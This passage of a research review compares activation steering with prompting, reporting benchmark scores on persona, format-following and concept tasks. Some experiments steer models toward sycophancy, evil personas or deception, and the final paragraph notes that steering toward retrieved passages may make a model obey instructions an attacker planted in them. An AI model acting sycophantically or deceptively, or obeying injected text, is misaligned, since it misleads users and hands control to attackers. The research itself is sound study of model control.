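If a response gets 1 point for the concept and 2 for each of the other two, its overall score is 3 / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 1.5. A zero on any of the three makes the overall score zero, so a model can't do well by repeating the concept and ignoring the request.

In the comparison, prompting averaged 0.894 out of 2, and ReFT-r1, the best steering method, averaged 0.543. A vector made by averaging differences, as Panickssery and colleagues did, averaged 0.239, and sparse autoencoder features averaged 0.165.

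Part of the sparse autoencoders' low score came from poorly labelled features. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) matched features to the topic tags on posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange and kept the best matches. On several of the site's forums, steering with these features scored about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, but prompting still did better. They note that the comparison can seem unfair because developers train these models to follow prompts. That training helps explain why prompting does better, but operators still benefit from it when they write a prompt.

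Saving memory is also a weak argument for steering. Zhengxuan Wu (2025) estimates in *On representation steering* that a 100-token instruction adds about 2.5% to the memory a typical 7-billion-parameter model needs for a 4,096-token context, while a steering vector adds about 0.02%. An operator would hardly notice the difference when retrieved passages already fill thousands of tokens.

### What a prompt changes at each token

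Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, looked for the reason that steering falls behind. They treat a prompt as a kind of steering that the model carries out itself. To measure it, they have a model write a response under an instruction, then run the model on that same response with and without the instruction:

change at a token = activation with the instruction − activation without it

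The response has the same words in both runs, so the instruction alone accounts for the difference.

A constant steering vector, which adds the same amount at every token, could reproduce these changes only if they all had the same direction and size. Heyman and Vandeputte consider a single direction plausible for many behaviours, but they found that the sizes vary widely. When they instructed Llama 3.2 3B to be sycophantic, the instruction strongly affected some tokens and barely affected others. The largest changes tended to come at sentence boundaries and where the response could become more or less sycophantic.

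In one example, a user complains that traditional holidays have become too commercial, and the model replies that it shares the user's sentiments wholeheartedly. The model can still agree or object at the start of a sentence like this, but by the middle, the words already written mostly determine the rest, which may be why the instruction has less effect there.

Suppose an instruction changes the activations at three tokens by 1, 1 and 7 along one direction. A constant steering vector set to the average change adds 3 at every token, which is too much for the first two and too little for the last. Raising the strength would correct the last token but increase the error on the first two.

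### Learning a strength for each token

Heyman and Vandeputte's method calculates the strength from the token's own activation:

strength = the larger of 0 and (w · old activation + b)

new activation = old activation + α × strength × z

Here z is the steering vector, and w and b are learned numbers that determine where to apply it. The operator sets α, which scales the effect. If w is (1, −1) and b is −1, an activation of (4, 1) gets a strength of 4 − 1 − 1 = 2. An activation of (2, 3) gets −2, which the formula raises to 0, so the method does not steer that token.

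The method is trained on responses that a model wrote under an instruction, excluding those that were incoherent or did not show the desired behaviour. Training adjusts w, b and z to bring the steered activations as close as possible to the prompted ones. Another version is trained only to make the prompted responses more probable, without matching activations. The paper also compares steering at one layer with steering at every layer, where each layer has its own w, b and z.

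### How close the copy comes

They measure the quality of the copy with a relative error:

error = length of (prompt's change − steering's change) / length of prompt's change

A perfect copy has an error of 0, and no steering has an error of 1. In the example with changes of 1, 1 and 7, the constant vector's errors are 2, 2 and 0.57. Their average is 1.52, so by this measure the constant vector is worse than no steering.

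Similarly, single-layer steering in Llama 3.2 3B pushed the error above 1 at the steered layer, and the error fell below 1 in later layers. Heyman and Vandeputte think the later layers partly undo the mismatch. By layer 26, ten layers after the edit, a constant vector's effect had begun to vary in strength across tokens in the same pattern as the prompt's.

Token-specific steering at every layer came closest to reproducing the prompt's activations. From layer 10 onwards, replacing a sycophancy instruction with this learned edit changed the activations less than rewording the instruction did. This comparison favours the edit, since its training minimized this kind of difference. The researchers also measured the error on responses that the prompt had produced, and the activations might differ more when the steered model writes its own text.

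Constant vectors at every layer also had low errors, yet they pointed in quite different directions from the token-specific ones, so a close match does not show that the edit works the same way as the prompt.

### Personas and concepts

The persona tests measured how well each method made a model evil, sycophantic or prone to hallucination. A language model scored how strongly each response showed the trait, from 0 to 100. Heyman and Vandeputte compared the methods at the strength where steered responses were as coherent as prompted ones, which prevents a method from scoring well by producing exaggerated nonsense. The table gives these persona scores alongside AxBench scores at layer 20. All the steering methods in the table except the averaged differences were trained to match the prompted activations.

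| Method | Persona: Llama 3.2 3B | Persona: Llama 3.1 8B | Persona: Qwen2.5 7B | AxBench: Gemma 2 2B | AxBench: Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaged differences, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 | 0.178 | 0.322 |
| Constant, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 | 0.311 | 0.903 |
| Token-specific, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 | 0.367 | 0.900 |
| Constant, every layer | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 | 0.783 | 1.053 |
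| Token-specific, every layer | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 | 0.871 | 1.120 |
| Prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 | 0.731 | 1.075 |

Token-specific steering at every layer beat the prompt in all five columns, though by only about one point on the two Llama models. The usual method, which steers with averaged activation differences at one layer, reached between a third and a half of the prompt's persona score.

Steering every layer made a larger difference than the token-specific strengths that Heyman and Vandeputte emphasize. On the persona tests, steering all layers instead of one raised the constant vector's score by 35 to 41 points. Using token-specific strengths changed the score by 9 to 25 points when one layer was steered, and by −3 to 5 points when every layer was.

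On AxBench, steering Gemma 2 2B scored 1.06 for including the concept, compared with 0.72 for the prompt, but the score for answering the request fell from 1.76 to 1.43. On Gemma 2 9B, that score fell less, from 1.86 to 1.74. Steering also learned from 72 examples per concept, written by a more capable model, while the prompt was a plain instruction. Adding some of those examples to the prompt might have narrowed the gap.

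Adapting the vector to the user's request also helps. In *HYPERSTEER*, Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025) trained a second network to read an instruction and the model's activations on the request, then produce a vector for that pair. With instructions from its training set, the network scored 0.742 on Gemma 2 2B and 1.091 on Gemma 2 9B, slightly above prompting. A version that read only the instruction scored 0.512 and 0.751. With new instructions, the full network scored 0.608 and 0.934, while prompting scored 0.762 and 1.091. Prompting has an advantage over methods that have to learn from examples, because an operator can write a new instruction in a minute and expect it to work.

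### Instructions about format

Heyman and Vandeputte found clearer limits to steering on IFEval, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check, such as answering in JSON, avoiding commas or writing a given number of sections. The table shows the percentage of responses that complied. The steering methods were trained to make the prompted responses more probable.

| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
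|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or steering | 11.9 | 10.6 | 6.8 | 11.4 |
| Constant, one layer | 11.6 | 10.7 | 19.0 | 13.4 |
| Token-specific, one layer | 62.8 | 54.9 | 62.7 | 66.1 |
| Constant, every layer | 61.9 | 36.9 | 69.2 | 50.4 |
| Token-specific, every layer | 69.0 | 68.7 | 61.1 | 71.9 |
| Prompt | 72.5 | 66.8 | 61.8 | 85.7 |
| Prompt and token-specific, one layer | 89.8 | 83.2 | 85.5 | 93.1 |

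Token-specific strengths mattered much more here. At one layer, a constant vector had almost no effect on three of the models, while token-specific strengths made all four comply more than half the time. The constant vector may have needed a higher strength than α = 1, which Heyman and Vandeputte used for both methods.

Prompting was well ahead on Gemma 2 9B and slightly ahead on Phi-3 mini. One reason is that some instructions contain a detail that a single vector can't represent. For example, a vector for "include several sections" doesn't specify whether the user wants two or three. When Heyman and Vandeputte removed the five types of instruction with such details, token-specific steering at every layer beat the prompt by 5 to 11 points on three models, but still trailed by 7 points on Gemma 2 9B.

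For several types of instruction, training the steering method to copy the prompted activations hardly reduced the error. The paper concludes that one direction per layer is too simple for these instructions. Training on the responses alone worked better, so steering sometimes produced the right format without reproducing the prompt's effect on the activations.

Adding single-layer steering to the prompt raised compliance by 7 to 24 points over the prompt alone and lowered coherence by up to 6 points out of 100. As with ContextFocus and PH3, the combination often did better than either method by itself.

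### Steering a single token

A prompt adds tokens that later tokens can attend to, whereas steering changes the activations of tokens that are already there. *One Token Can Be Enough* (Zhu and Zhu, 2026) works out when the two have the same effect on an attention head.

Suppose an attention head gives two tokens a weight of 1 each, and they contribute 0 and 2. Its output is the weighted average, (0 + 2) / 2 = 1. Adding a prompt token with a weight of 2 and a contribution of 5 changes the output to (0 + 2 + 2 × 5) / 4 = 3. Steering can produce the same output without the extra token by giving the second token the combined weight of both, 3, and their weighted average contribution, 4, because (0 + 3 × 4) / 4 is also 3.

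Zhu and Zhu prove that steering a token's activation can match a prompt's effect if some direction changes how much attention the token receives without changing what it contributes. Their proof covers one layer and keeps the other activations fixed. The match is exact only for some of the later tokens that might attend to the steered one. For the rest, the possible error grows with their distance from that group. In tests on OLMo 3 7B, the error also tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens. Real instructions have many tokens and act through every layer, so this result doesn't prove that steering can replace them.

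It did suggest a simple change to the usual method. In prefix steering, as Zhu and Zhu call it, they add an ordinary averaged-difference vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. They tested this on four Qwen3 and OLMo 3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters. The tasks covered refusing harmful requests, sentiment, politeness and two ways of formatting the final answer to a mathematics problem.

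Steering one to five tokens often kept most of the control that came from steering throughout the response, and reduced accuracy less on general knowledge or mathematics questions. Steering one token usually preserved more accuracy than steering five, but gave weaker control. Brief steering at the start still influenced the format of the final answer after the model had worked through a problem. Zhu and Zhu can't tell whether the effect persists through the altered activations or through the first few words, as when a response that starts with "Sorry" continues as a refusal.

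Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the final answer in a box. Steering gave stronger control over refusals and plain-text answers. Zhu and Zhu suggest that the models already tend to box mathematical answers, which would make an instruction to use a box easier to follow than one to use plain text.

Prefix steering may be compatible with Heyman and Vandeputte's finding that a prompt acts strongly at many points in a response. A prompt is in place before the response begins, and later tokens draw on it through attention. A single steered token could also affect later tokens through attention, some more than others. Both papers give reasons to doubt that adding the same vector at every token is the best default.

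### Broad goals and specific ones

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, tested how well steering works as goals become more specific. They wrote goals about personality, sentiment and language at three levels of specificity. A broad goal might be to express enthusiasm, a more specific one to use celebratory emphasis, and the most specific to include the word "hooray". Their scoring resembles AxBench's but runs from 0 to 4. The table averages their scores over the three subjects and three models (Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B). RePS trains a vector on pairs of matching and non-matching responses.

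| Method | Broad goal | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No method | 0.99 | 1.02 | 0.07 |
| Instruction | 2.85 | 3.06 | 2.98 |
| Instruction with three examples | 3.14 | 3.36 | 3.20 |
| Averaged differences | 2.79 | 2.80 | 0.13 |
| RePS | 2.89 | 2.75 | 1.31 |

Steering roughly matched a plain instruction on broad goals, but not an instruction with examples. It did somewhat worse on manner of expression and failed badly on exact wording, where steering with averaged differences did hardly better than using no method. Xu and colleagues don't claim to have found the best layer and strength for every goal, especially the more specific ones, but poor tuning alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large.

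In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives average scores out of 100 for how well the responses showed the behaviour.

| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
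| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can change a model's dispositions but can't supply the knowledge needed to portray Marie Curie convincingly. The model evidently had this knowledge, since a prompt naming her was enough to bring it out, but the steering vector failed to retrieve it. They steered only at layer 15 and acknowledge that some behaviours might respond better at another layer.

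Steering lowered the average score for relevance to the question to 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting, and lowered the average coherence score from about 88 to 49.3. These averages cover all trials. If those trials include the strongest settings, where coherence approached zero, the averages exaggerate the damage steering does at a sensible strength.

### What should carry over to supplied context

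Steering did worst when the vector had to supply something specific, such as a scientist's biography, the word "hooray" or the number of sections. This weakness should matter less when the prompt contains a passage with the answer, because steering then only has to make the model prefer that answer to the remembered one. Bas and Novak limit their conclusion to knowledge that is not "already present in the context". A preference for the passage is closer to a personality trait than to a biography. Anand and colleagues' results fit this view, since one vector did about as well as the opinion-and-instruction prompt on single-fact questions.

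Prompting is more likely to remain better than steering when an instruction has conditions. For example, an operator may want the model to use the passage if it answers the question, and otherwise to say that it doesn't know. A constant vector pushes the model towards the passage in both cases. A method that varies the steering strength by token, as SHIFT's gates do, might learn to distinguish the two cases if trained on suitable examples.

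Steering a model towards the passage is also likely to make its answers less relevant. A vector that makes a model mention a concept can distract it from the user's request, and one that favours the passage can make it repeat a name that doesn't answer the question. Goyal and Daumé's results with distractors suggest this.

Token-specific strengths are less certain to help. In a short factual answer, the choice between context and memory often comes at the first word, so steering the last token of the prompt may be enough. SpARE and Lou and colleagues' vector already do this, whereas ContextFocus steers every token after the prompt. Stopping after a few tokens might keep most of ContextFocus's effect and reduce the looping that Anand and colleagues saw at high strengths. A long answer would better test whether the effect of early steering lasts, because it may draw on the passage for several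 names and dates.

Zhu and Zhu's result with plain-text answers suggests that steering can add the most when an instruction goes against a model's default behavior. A knowledge conflict is such a case, but in Ho and colleagues' experiments steering clearly beat the best instruction only on Mistral.

Resistance to attack is the advantage of steering least likely to carry over to context use. Wu thinks steering may be safer than prompting where hostile text could override an instruction, because text in the prompt can't delete a vector. But a vector that makes a model rely on retrieved passages might also make it more likely to follow instructions an attacker has planted in them.
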